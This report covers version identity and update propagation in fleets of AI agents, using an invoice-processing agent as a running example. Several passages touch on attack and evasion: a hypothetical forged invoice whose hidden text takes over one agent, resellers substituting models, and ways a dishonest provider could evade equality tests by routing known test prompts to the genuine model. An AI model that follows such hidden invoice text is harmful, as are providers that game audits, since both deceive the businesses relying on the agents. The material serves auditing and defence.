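# Governing fleets of AI agents: version identity and the spread of updates

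## What an AI agent consists of and how a change reaches it

An AI agent is a computer system that uses tools to pursue a task over several steps. Its central component is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model takes in an observation, reasons about it, acts, and receives a new observation, which starts the next round. The action may be a web search, a database query or a message to another agent.

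A deployment is one installed or running agent, with its own user, data and permissions. A fleet is all the deployments that share a model, a set of instructions or some other part. A single edit to a shared part can change how thousands of agents behave at once. But each deployment also has its own parts and update settings, so the same edit can fail to reach many of them.

Suppose a software company runs an agent that handles invoices for 4,000 small businesses, with one deployment for each. The agent reads the supplier, amount and bank account on each incoming invoice, compares them with the order, and then either prepares the payment or passes the invoice to a person. Each deployment runs 50 times a day, so the fleet makes 200,000 runs a day. The company tested the agent in March, and a manager approved it. In June, a client asks why the payment for an invoice went to the wrong account.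 To answer, the company has to know what the manager approved, whether that is what is running, and who can change it.

### The parts of a deployed agent

| Part | What it contributes | In the invoice agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads, reasons and chooses each action | A model that reads scanned invoices | The provider (the company that supplies it); the operator (whoever runs the deployments), by choosing another |
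| Standing instructions | Text that the model receives at the start of every task | "Ask a person before paying a new account" | Provider and operator, each for their own text |
| Program around the model | Carries out the model's actions and selects which earlier steps the model sees | The agent software on the company's servers | The software's publisher, through new releases |
| Skill | A written procedure for one kind of task | How to check an invoice against an order | Its author, the operator, anyone with upload rights |
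| Tools | Operations on other systems | Mailbox, accounting system, bank | The operator; whoever runs the system behind the tool |
| Memory | Notes from earlier runs | A supplier's usual bank account | The agent as it works; sometimes the user |
| Permissions | Limits on what the agent may do unasked | May send payments below 500 euros | The operator and the client |

The other rows matter as much as the model, though people tend to identify an agent by its model. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them in the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort", a setting for how long the model reasons, from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning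 once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models.

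Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause of the idle-session bug alone. An operator who recorded only the model's name would have seen no change in those records.

A tool offers an operation, as Zhou and colleagues put it, but no guidance on using it. A skill supplies that guidance, such as when to search rather than rely on memory, and what to do when a search fails. Either can change while the rest of the agent stays the same, and tools can even change in the middle of a job. OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* (2026) on 30 October that developers using its service for building agents could replace the whole tool list of a session already under way, with some replacements taking effect at the model's next call.

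### The skill format

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) found that researchers use the word "skill" for at least six different things, including program code and small add-ons trained into a model. The sense that matters for fleets is the folder format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and published as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the design.

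Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a text file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header, which must include a name of up to 64 characters and a description of what the skill does and when to use it, in up to 1,024 characters. For the invoice agent, the description might be "Checks supplier invoices against purchase orders. Use when a message contains an invoice." The instructions follow the header and are written in ordinary language, with no required format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

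An agent loads all this in stages. At startup the model receives only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word). When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md, which the standard advises keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the remaining files only if the task requires them. If a skill includes scripts, the agent runs them, and according to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, only their output reaches the model. The model therefore would not normally detect that a script has changed.

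The model judges afresh each time whether a task matches a skill's description. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) calls this selection probabilistic and points out that no compiler verifies it, as one would check ordinary code for errors. If the description becomes vaguer, the model can leave good instructions unread. One failure that Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* tells administrators to test for is a new skill with a description so broad that the model picks it instead of an existing one. The invoice skill could therefore stop working because someone installed another skill beside it, even if the invoice skill itself had not changed since its approval.

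The standard is loose about versions and permissions. It doesn't require a version number, and if an author writes one into a free-form field, nothing ties it to the content of the folder. Another field lists tools that the skill may use without asking. This field is experimental and support for it varies between agents, so the same folder can bring different permissions in two products. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) called the format "quite heavily under-specified" when it came out. It still spread quickly. OpenAI added skills to the documentation of its programming agent, Codex, within days, and GitHub (2026), which hosts much of the world's open-source code, lists Cursor, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and its own Copilot among the agents that accept them. By July 2026, public projects on GitHub contained some 3.8 million SKILL.md files.

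### Pinning and content hashes

An operator can keep a component unchanged by pinning it, which fixes the deployment to one exact version until someone chooses to change it. How much a pin guarantees depends on how it identifies the version. A version label such as "v1.2.0" is a name someone gave a release. A content hash is a short code computed from the file itself, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. If two people compute the same hash, they can assume their files are identical, whatever the labels.

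In April 2026 GitHub built version pinning and change detection into a command for installing skills. A user can pin a skill to a release label or to a "commit", a saved state of the project identified by a hash, and the command then skips that skill during updates. For unpinned skills, the command compares the source folder's hash at installation with its current hash, so it detects edits even if the version number hasn't changed. Pinning to a label is weaker than pinning to a commit, because the project's owner, or an intruder with the owner's account, may be able to attach the label to different content. GitHub therefore lets authors publish releases that even administrators cannot alter afterwards, but does not require them to.

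A hash can verify only the bytes it was computed from. Destefanis and colleagues hashed SKILL.md alone, and they caution that folders with identical SKILL.md files may hold different scripts. If the invoice company checked only that file, it would miss a rewritten script for comparing bank accounts, so the hash has to cover the whole folder. Anthropic advises businesses to compute hashes for the skills they have reviewed and to check them again at deployment. It also publishes a signed list of hashes with each release of Claude Code, so that customers can confirm that a program file came from Anthropic unaltered. A matching hash shows that the content is unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the approved version was good.

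Operators cannot use this method on hosted models, because they reach these models over the internet and never hold the files they would need to hash. They have to rely on the provider's name for the model. A pin to a hosted model also stops working when the provider retires the model. In August 2026 OpenAI gave users of four speech-transcription models six months' notice that it would shut them down.

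### Five routes for a change

The provider can make changes on its own servers without any operator installing anything. Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI points the name "chat-latest" at whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, updated it in August, October and November 2026, and recommends other models for products. The model behind a name that looks fixed can also change. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI released the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later it repaired a fault in how they encoded images, which had made them worse at understanding pictures, and kept both names. It advised customers who work with images to rerun their tests. If the invoice company had switched to GPT-6 Sol on release day, its fleet would have made about 600,000 runs with the fault and then continued on the repaired model under the same name. The repair was an improvement,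 but the company would still have had to retest any rule it had tuned to the poorer image reading, such as when to send a blurred scan to a person.

Installed software can also update itself. Anthropic documents that, by default, a standard installation of Claude Code checks for new releases at startup and periodically afterwards, downloads them in the background and switches to them at the next start. Customers can turn updates off or choose a "stable" channel, which runs about a week behind and skips releases with serious faults. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, leaves its updater off until the owner enables it, according to its *Automatic updates*. Its stable channel then spreads installations over time, and each update waits up to 15 minutes for current work to finish. With either agent, two deployments with the same settings can run different releases at the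 same time because only one has restarted. Customers who turn updates off also miss fixes. Anthropic fixed the idle-session bug in a numbered release on 10 April, and a customer who had turned updates off a week earlier would have kept the bug.

An operator can change a pinned version on purpose. To do this carefully, the invoice company tests the new version of its skill, changes the version number in its deployments' settings, and keeps the old version in case it needs to go back. Services that host skills can reduce the change to moving one pointer. Microsoft keeps two pointers for each skill. One marks the newest upload, and the other marks the default, which applies whenever a request names no version. At Anthropic, a request that names no version gets the newest upload, so anyone in the shared workspace who uploads a new version immediately changes what agents in daily use are running.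 If the invoice company's settings named no version, an employee who uploaded a half-finished draft under Anthropic's rule would put it into use for all 4,000 clients, without anyone having decided to release it.

Developers mostly reuse skills by copying folders from one project to another, and Destefanis and colleagues found that 50.5% of the SKILL.md files they collected were exact copies of another file in the collection. A plain copy has no link to its source. If the author corrects a mistake, the copies still contain it, and anyone who holds a copy can edit it without the author's knowledge. The editor may be an agent, since Li surveys many systems in which agents rewrite skills that they and other agents load later. GitHub's command partly restores the link by writing the skill's origin and hash into the header of SKILL.md, so they are copied with the file, but anyone who can edit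 the file can also edit those lines. Even a single company may hold several unlinked copies. Anthropic explains that a skill uploaded to its chat product does not appear in its programming interface or in Claude Code, so a customer who uses the skill in more than one of them has to maintain each copy separately.

The last route is outside content that a skill tells the agent to read, which can change without a release or a new file. Suppose the invoice skill tells the agent to look up current tax rules on a certain web page, and the owner of that page rewrites it. The skill's folder still matches its hash and the pinned version is the same, but the model now works from different text. Anthropic warns that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe if the outside sources it relies on change. The exposure depends on where the skill runs. Skills have no network access in Anthropic's programming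 interface, but in Claude Code they have as much as any other program on the user's computer. The invoice company could copy the tax rules into the skill's folder, where the hash would cover them, but it would then have to update them itself whenever the law changed.

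## What counts as the same version of an agent

The invoice company has to find out whether the agent that sent a client's payment to the wrong account in June is the same agent its manager approved in March. The answer depends on whether "the same" refers to the agent's label, contents, behaviour or authority. An agent can keep any one of these while the other three change.

### Four senses of "the same"

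Two agents with the same label, meaning the same name or version number, may run on different models and behave differently. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, often to customers in countries that the original provider does not serve. (An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a hosted model.) The team tested 24 endpoints, each a single model at one provider's address, from three of these services. They used a fingerprint test, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers to chosen questions, and 11 endpoints failed. On a set of medical exam questions, the model that the services sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37%, against 84% for the one Google serves directly. Failing the fingerprint test is evidence of a substitution, but not proof, and Zhang and colleagues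 draw no conclusion about the sellers' intent. A customer who does receive a substitute probably can't find out who is responsible, because anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17 services the team identified.

Two agents have the same contents if their files match byte for byte, which a content hash can show. Suppose the invoice company sells its business, and the buyer keeps every file unaltered but renames the agent. The web page of tax rules that the invoice skill relies on has since changed, so the agent now holds back invoices it used to pay. Every hash still matches, although the label, the behaviour and the responsible company have all changed.

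A test of whether two agents behave the same needs a stated tolerance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. For example, two agents might count as the same if they make the same decision on at least 995 of 1,000 test invoices. If a client leaves the invoice company for a competitor whose agent agrees with the old one on 998, the client still has the same agent by this measure, even though it has a different name and different files, and a different company runs it.

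An agent keeps the same authority if it is allowed to do the same things for the same people and the same party is accountable for it. The invoice company might replace its agent with a new product, built on another model, that pays suppliers every Friday instead of immediately. The clients' mandate, the 500-euro limit and the company's liability could all carry over, even though the agent's name, files and behaviour would be new.

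A client who has lost money mainly needs to know who is responsible, while an engineer looking for the cause needs the agent's exact contents. The manager who approved the agent in March had seen test results, which described how one set of files behaved under one set of permissions. If the company recorded only "Invoice Agent 3.2 approved", it has just the label, which proves less than a record of who was responsible, what the agent contained or how it behaved in tests.

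### Types and instances

"The agent" can also mean either the product that 4,000 clients use or the individual one that handled a particular invoice. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the difference between the Boeing 747 as an aircraft model and an individual 747, whose operator keeps its maintenance history under its tail number. The paper calls the individual agent an instance and defines it as one user together with one context window (the text a model can take into account at a time). In practice, an instance is roughly one chat session.

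The proposed ID consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to the instance. The attributes are any information that could matter to someone who deals with the instance. They may describe its behaviour (earlier incidents), its properties (test results), its context (standing instructions, memory) or its relationships (which instance started it, and which ones it started). An attribute can also apply to more than one instance. For example, an incident record may concern a single session, everything one user has done, the version of GPT-4 from 9 April 2024, or all versions of GPT-4.

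Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier with a system part and an instance part, separated by a colon. One of the invoice company's identifiers might be "invoice-agent-3.2:client0817-run5521". The system part should change if the underlying model changes or if someone fine-tunes it (trains it further). A session that a user closes and reopens would keep its ID, so its history stays attached, but asking for a second answer to the same question would create a new instance, since the two lines of conversation no longer affect each other.

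Instances need their own IDs because two instances of one system can behave differently. A user may have given one unusual instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked it. Suppose a forged invoice contains hidden text that takes over the agent at client 817. All 4,000 deployments still have the same label and files. The company needs to stop that agent, trace any further agents it has started, and leave the other 3,999 running. A bank or mail service that notices the odd behaviour could block the access key the agent used there, but the agent could continue elsewhere under other keys. If the agent had to present the same ID everywhere, the services could report that ID to the company, which could then match their reports.

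An ID is useful only if others can trust it. Chan and colleagues list three ways to cheat: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing one and attributing it to a reputable company, and attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. Encryption and digital signatures can counter these, but they can't ensure that the ID's attributes are accurate. For example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card, the document that describes the system and its tests. The scheme also wouldn't have exposed every change of version. Under its rule about models, the system identifier would have stayed the same for a customer who used the model Claude Opus 4.6 throughout the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. The new standing instruction would have appeared only if someone had added it to the attributes.

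A deployment is a level between the type and the instance. Client 817's deployment runs about 1,500 times a month with a shared memory, so a false note the agent saves in one run can misdirect a payment in a later one. For an agent like this, each session's ID would have to link to an ID for the deployment. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials, beginning with agents that move money or contact people, rather than compulsory registration.

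### What a manifest can prove

A single product name can cover hundreds of versions of an agent. Suppose the invoice company has three versions in service of each of five components: the model, the standing instructions, the agent program, the invoice skill and the set of tools. If any version of one component can run with any version of the others, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 possible combinations. The company sells all of them as "Invoice Agent", but the manager approved only one. If the 4,000 deployments were spread evenly, about 16 would share each combination.

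Such mixtures arise in well-run fleets too. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team behind Claude's Research feature kept old and new versions running side by side and shifted traffic gradually, because an abrupt update could have reached agents halfway through a job. It also warns that a change to instructions, models or interfaces can alter behaviour that someone has already accepted. To test all 243 combinations on 1,000 invoices, the company would need 243,000 runs, somewhat more than the whole fleet's work in a day. Each further version of a single component would add 81 combinations and 81,000 runs.

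A manifest at least lets the company know which combination of components each client has. It lists every component with its exact version and, where the company holds the files, their content hash. If the company writes the lists in a fixed order and hashes each one, every deployment gets a short code, and deployments with the same code have the same list. The company can then count how many of the 4,000 match the code from March, and it can sign that code so that nobody can substitute another list without detection. A different code shows that something has changed, possibly just a comma in the instructions, but the company has to compare the two lists to find out what.

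The manifest's hash covers only what is in the list. The list gives only an address for the tax-rules page and a name for the hosted model, so the hash stays the same when the content of the page or the model behind the name changes. If the company includes memory in the list, nearly every deployment will have a different hash within a day, because each agent notes different suppliers, and the hashes will no longer show which deployments match. If the company leaves memory out, the check will miss a false bank account in an agent's notes. The company could keep a second hash for memory, which would show when the notes changed but not whether they were right.

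The same agent can also treat the same invoice differently on two runs, because its model picks each token by a weighted random draw from the likely candidates. The probabilities used in the draw vary too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average. They attribute such fluctuations to other requests processed in the same batch and to differences in hardware and software between servers. So even a perfect manifest can't settle the June complaint. If the approved agent sends one payment in 2,000 to the wrong account, the fleet will misdirect about 100 a day without any change of version. One wrong payment therefore doesn't show that the version has changed, but a rise from 100 a day to 300 would be good reason to suspect it.

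### Changes under an unchanged name

The clearest documented case of a server-side change comes from August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its models. On 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change made it far more common, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. On 25 August, a wrong setting on another group of servers began to put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the same days, a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

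The models kept their names throughout, and a hash of the model files would presumably have matched too, because the faults were in the servers. Customers' experience depended on where they bought access and on chance. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Their later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The share of misdirected requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users had complained since early August, but their complaints were at first hard to tell from the usual ones. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025),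 on 12 September, more than two weeks after the compiler fault appeared.

The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026 came from changes to the product, and Anthropic found that its API was unaffected. If the invoice company had written its own agent program and called Claude through the API, the 2025 faults could have affected it but the 2026 faults would not have. The bug that kept erasing the agent's reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests, and two unrelated experiments then made it hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. Users noticed the decline but had no way to prove it. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

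### Testing a hosted model from outside

Customers who cannot inspect a hosted model can still compare its answers with those of a copy they trust. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy, for instance one that runs from the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) published by the developer. The tester then counts at how many positions two answers have the same token, and computes

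D = (average agreement within the reference answers) + (average agreement within the API's answers) − 2 × (average agreement between the two sets).

If answers of 50 tokens agree at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 9 between the sets, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To learn how large D gets by chance, the tester repeats the calculation with pairs of samples both drawn from the reference copy. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Eleven served something measurably different from what Meta had published. Some were as far from the original as a different model would be.

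Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for ways to get past such tests. A common way to cut running costs is to store a model's weights at lower precision, which slightly alters its answers. Programs trained to tell the two versions apart by their text did no better than chance, and the equality test caught the change less than 20% of the time on smaller models. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either, because models usually gave their family name at most, and one line of standing instructions could make them claim another. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

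Later methods are cheaper and can run continuously. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues request a single token, record these probabilities, and check whether their averages have changed since the last round. The tester compares the endpoint with its own earlier results, so this method doesn't require a reference copy. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the equality test.

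In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes without using token probabilities. They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one appears. The check takes three new answers per prompt. If nothing has changed, three answers will still agree by chance a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), so the team averaged over five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

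A provider might also swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect this even though honest providers run the same model with different randomness settings, repetition penalties and standing instructions. The auditor needs the model's weights and uses them to score how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest differences in settings shift all the scores together, and the auditor removes that shift by choosing the one randomness setting that centres the batch on zero. Answers from another model still stand out individually. The auditor counts the scores more than three standard deviations above the centre and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce, which was between five and eight in 200 in the team's trials.

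| Test | Answers needed per check | Detection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test (Gao and colleagues) | About 250 from each side, over 25 prompts | Median of 77% for altered versions, with 5% false alarms | Needs a trusted copy; weak on slight changes |
| Token probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | 10 before and 10 after, one token each | Scores a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time | Only 23% of endpoints returned probabilities |
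| Tied tokens (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | 50 before and 3 after, for each of 5 prompts | The same measure gives about 90% | Found no usable prompt on about a fifth of endpoints |
| Surprising answers (Mei and colleagues) | 200 | With 10% of requests swapped, at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings; at most 6.9% false alarms | Needs the model's weights |

In the trial by Mei and colleagues, the equality test detected none of the 10% swaps once they had calibrated it to tolerate the same range of honest settings. Their own method performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which is a problem for version control. It detected 10% swaps in 69% of audits when the test used one provider's copy of the older release and answers of ordinary length. It almost never detected swaps to the developer's own copy, even when a quarter of the requests went to the old release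 and the auditor doubled the sample. The method also doesn't work for closed models such as Claude or GPT, because outsiders do not have their weights.

Monitoring has found frequent changes in deployed endpoints. In 2025, hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. The 2026 study followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, a considerably higher rate. Neither figure represents the whole market, because the later study drew on the cheaper endpoints and the earlier one found no change on any of OpenAI's 19. One of the eight changes has a public explanation. According to its changelog, the provider Together AI redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model of twice the size on 29 January 2026. A customer who had pinned that name and did not read the changelog would have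 kept sending requests to that name.

Most of the other changes remain unexplained. When the 2025 team asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. None of these tests can show whether a change came from a new model, a new chip or a new setting. Cai and colleagues see a possible solution in trusted execution environments, secure hardware that can give a customer evidence of which model is running. Customers could then do something like a hash check on hosted models, but only if providers agreed to install the hardware.

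### Whether acceptable behaviour is enough

There is a good case that the invoice company should care only whether its agent pays the right people. A rule requiring exactly the same model would have kept the faulty version of GPT-6 Sol in use when OpenAI repaired it in September 2026. A measurable difference may also be irrelevant to the job. Gao and colleagues found that their measure of distance between endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming tasks.

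The company knows the agent's behaviour only on the cases it has tried. If 1,000 test invoices produce no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of processing 1,000 invoices without one (0.997 to the power of 1,000). At 200,000 runs a day, that rate would produce 600 errors a day. A tolerance also leaves room for carefully targeted harm. If an intruder altered the script that compares bank accounts to accept a false account for one supplier, the agent could still agree with the approved version on more than 995 of 1,000 test invoices.

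Average scores can also hide a change in the kinds of mistakes an agent makes. Gao and colleagues compared one provider's endpoint for a Llama model with a version of the same model stored at much lower precision. Both scored similarly poorly on the programming tasks, but the endpoint produced incorrect code while the low-precision version produced nonsense. A reviewer would spot the nonsense at once but might well accept the incorrect code, so two agents with equal scores can need different supervision.

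The objection therefore holds for the decision whether to keep an agent running, but the company still needs to know which version is running. The tests from March are evidence about the June agent only if nothing relevant has changed since, and comparing hashes to check this takes far less work than running the tests again. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators rely on the same assumption when they assess a system once and expect the API to keep serving the same model. If the manifest matches, the company can rely on the March results for everything the manifest covers. If it doesn't, the company can look up the difference and decide whether a changed comma justifies rerunning the test on 1,000 invoices. The company can't check the hosted model this way, so it can only know that the agent still behaves acceptably by continuing to run the test invoices, even in weeks when the provider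 has announced nothing.

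## How skill updates spread and where they stop

The invoice company can compare its 4,000 deployments with an approved manifest, but other people wrote some of the components on that list. Suppose the company and 1,000 other businesses took the same invoice skill from a public marketplace. In May the skill's author notices that one instruction lets agents accept a new bank account whenever the supplier's name matches, and corrects it. If the businesses' agents update automatically, nearly all of them have the correction within days. If each business copied the skill's folder into its own project, only those that fetch the new version get the correction. Mistakes spread in the same way. If the author had added the bad instruction in May, businesses that update automatically would have received it, while those with older copies would have escaped it.

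### Automatic updating

Claude Code installs marketplace skills as part of plugins, packages that may also contain tools and other extensions. According to Anthropic, plugins update in the background, like Claude Code itself, and new versions load at the next launch or when the user asks for a reload. By default, automatic updating is on for Anthropic's official marketplaces and off for others.

Whether a correction counts as an update depends on how the author labels versions. Under Anthropic's rules for marketplaces, if a plugin has a version string, existing users receive an update only when that string changes. If an author corrects the invoice skill but leaves the string at "1.4", the correction won't reach existing installations. If the plugin has no version string, the commit hash serves as the version, so every new commit goes out as an update, including unfinished work.

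A product can also combine pinning with automatic updating. In *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*, a thread on the forum of the programming agent Cursor, Msusu asked whether plugin authors could change an installation without the user's consent. According to the reply, Cursor fetches reviewed marketplace updates automatically and pins the installed version to a commit internally. Such a pin identifies the installed version, but it changes with every update, so it doesn't keep the agent unchanged.

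Automatic updating makes a fault easier to trace, because the publisher can name the faulty version and when it was the latest. Any deployment that updated during that time may have used it. Once the repair has gone out, however, nobody can tell from the installed versions which deployments had the fault. The invoice company would need a log of the version each run loaded. If the faulty version was the latest for two days, the company might have to check up to 400,000 runs.

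### How often copies follow their source

Most of the public evidence on how skills spread concerns copies. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) compared skills on the marketplace skills.sh with skills in people's own projects. (These are not the Gao and colleagues who devised the equality test.) They collected 18,463 marketplace skills, each with at least 20 installations by 4 March 2026, and 23,199 skills from 5,876 GitHub projects, leaving out collections and tutorials. They found 3,709 links between the two groups.

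To find a link, the team looked for a marketplace skill with the same name as the project's skill. It then compared the two instruction texts, A and B:

similarity = 2 × (length of the longest sequence of characters that both texts contain in the same order) ÷ (length of A + length of B).

Identical texts score 1. If the marketplace text has 10,000 characters, the project's has 8,000, and they share 7,200 in the same order, the score is 14,400 ÷ 18,000 = 0.8. The team counted any pair that scored 0.1 or more as a link. This threshold is low, but two of the researchers examined 30 pairs that scored between 0.1 and 0.3 and judged 28 to be real reuse. Another 30 pairs with matching names but scores below 0.1 all turned out to be independent. The method misses copies that someone renamed or rewrote heavily, and it leaves out the less popular marketplace skills. It also counts every link as a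 copy from the marketplace to the project, although the author may have written the skill for the project and published it later.

To study updates, Gao and colleagues kept only software engineering skills, which left 2,462 reused skills. Three quarters of these entered the project almost word for word. Owners never changed 1,295 of the 2,462 after copying them, and about 520 of those copies (40.2%) missed a later change at the source. In another 689 cases, both the copy and the source changed. Of these copies, 429 diverged, meaning their text was less than 99% similar to the source's at the time of the source's first update.

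In total, the source changed in about 1,210 cases, and about 260 copies (21%) matched it afterwards. This share may be too high, because a copy that missed a small change would still count as a match. For example, raising a payment limit from 500 to 5,000 euros alters far less than 1% of a 10,000-character skill. But the study followed projects only until 4 May 2026, and some owners may have updated their copies later.

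*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) reports almost the same figure using a different method. The study used the dated commits of public GitHub projects to reconstruct 2,193,119 occasions on which a project acquired a skill, and found that only 20.9% of copies picked up a later edit of their source. A single snapshot would have understated this rate more than threefold, because without dates an updated copy looks exactly like a fresh copy of the new version.

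Copied program files seem to receive updates more often than skills do. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 47% and 84% of copied files adopt security fixes from the original. The comparison somewhat favors program files, since owners have more reason to fetch a security fix than any other kind of edit.

Seddik also grouped projects that held the same version of a skill in the same week. When one project's copy changed, all the others moved to the same new version in only 11.1% of cases, however long the study observed them. Copies with a single owner had 3.3 times the odds of changing together. If the invoice company keeps separate copies of its skill in several projects, it can expect them to change together more often than copies with different owners, but it can't expect them to stay identical without deliberate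 effort.

People also copy from copies. One skill with web design guidelines reached 972 projects over 12 generations of copying. If every owner checked only the copy they took theirs from, and followed its changes at the average rate of 20.9%, a repair would reach about 4% of the second generation (0.209 × 0.209) and less than 1% of the third.

### Finding every copy of a faulty skill

To warn everyone who still has the bad instruction, the invoice skill's author can start by searching for the content hash of the faulty file. One search can find many copies, since the 3.8 million files that Destefanis and colleagues collected contain only 1,877,981 distinct texts, but it misses every copy that someone has edited.

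*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how many redundant skills a search by hash misses. Among 137,470 skills, exact hashing identified 20,016 redundant entries. The paper's program, which compares the header, instructions and code of two skills separately, identified 81,427. On a test set of 300 pairs, the program found 139 of the 150 true matches, and about 5% of the matches it reported were wrong.

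A wider search also brings in skills that don't have the fault. Starting from 938 skills with security-relevant code, Zhu and colleagues traced 6,376 related skills, but only 2,676 of these contained the same pattern as the skill they were traced from. Someone would have to inspect the rest. Similarity doesn't prove that one skill came from another, because two authors may have worked from the same manual.

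Copies seldom record where they came from. In the 690,500 cases of ordinary file copying that He and colleagues examined, 4.3% documented the origin and 2.0% the version. They describe a library for three-dimensional data, PointCloudLibrary, that contained code copied from the compression library zlib. A vulnerability in that code went unfixed for nearly nine years after it became public, because no scanner could connect the copy with the warning about zlib. People who adapt skills sometimes remove information about their origin. In a sample of 188 altered copies, Gao and colleagues found changes to the details of origin and distribution in 17.6%, typically because the new owner had deleted the licence or the author's name.

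Reconstructing the origin afterwards is also unreliable. Seddik compared reconstructed origins with the records in 1,534 folders where an installation program had noted the source and date. The reconstructed date was within a week of the recorded date in 94.6% of cases, but the source matched in only 26.7%. The reconstructed source was usually a large catalogue that had held the skill earlier. An author who relied on this method would often warn the catalogue's owner and miss the project the skill had actually spread from.

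All these searches cover only public files, which may not be in use by any running agent. Destefanis and colleagues' collection leaves out private projects, side branches and inactive projects. If the 1,000 businesses keep the invoice skill in private systems, its author can't find any of them by searching, and 100 public matches may all be abandoned experiments. The studies show how developers maintain skill files, but not how many working agents have a particular fault.

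### Why authors revise skills

In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 84,200 skills from GitHub, each with more than three commits, and 750,898 related commits. They found that 83.1% of the gaps between consecutive revisions were shorter than a week. Skill authors evidently revise in bursts, often soon after writing a skill, so people who copy a new skill in its first days are likely to miss the most changes. How much this matters depends on what the updates changed.

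For 5,628 of the more active skills, the team had a language model label the reason for each change, and its labels matched human ones 84% of the time. About half of the changes (50.37%) improved skills that already worked, and few were made for security. The improvements included adding missing steps and expanding the description so that agents would load the skill more readily.

Huang and colleagues then ran two scanners on skills before and after 876 commits that they had confirmed as security improvements. Cisco's scanner reported fewer high or critical risks after 15.2% of the commits and more after 12.5%. Snyk's reported fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. The number stayed the same after the rest. The repairs may still have worked, because a skill with no serious findings beforehand can't show a drop, and a scanner may not detect the weakness the author meant to fix. But an operator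 can't assume that an update described as a security fix has made the skill measurably safer.

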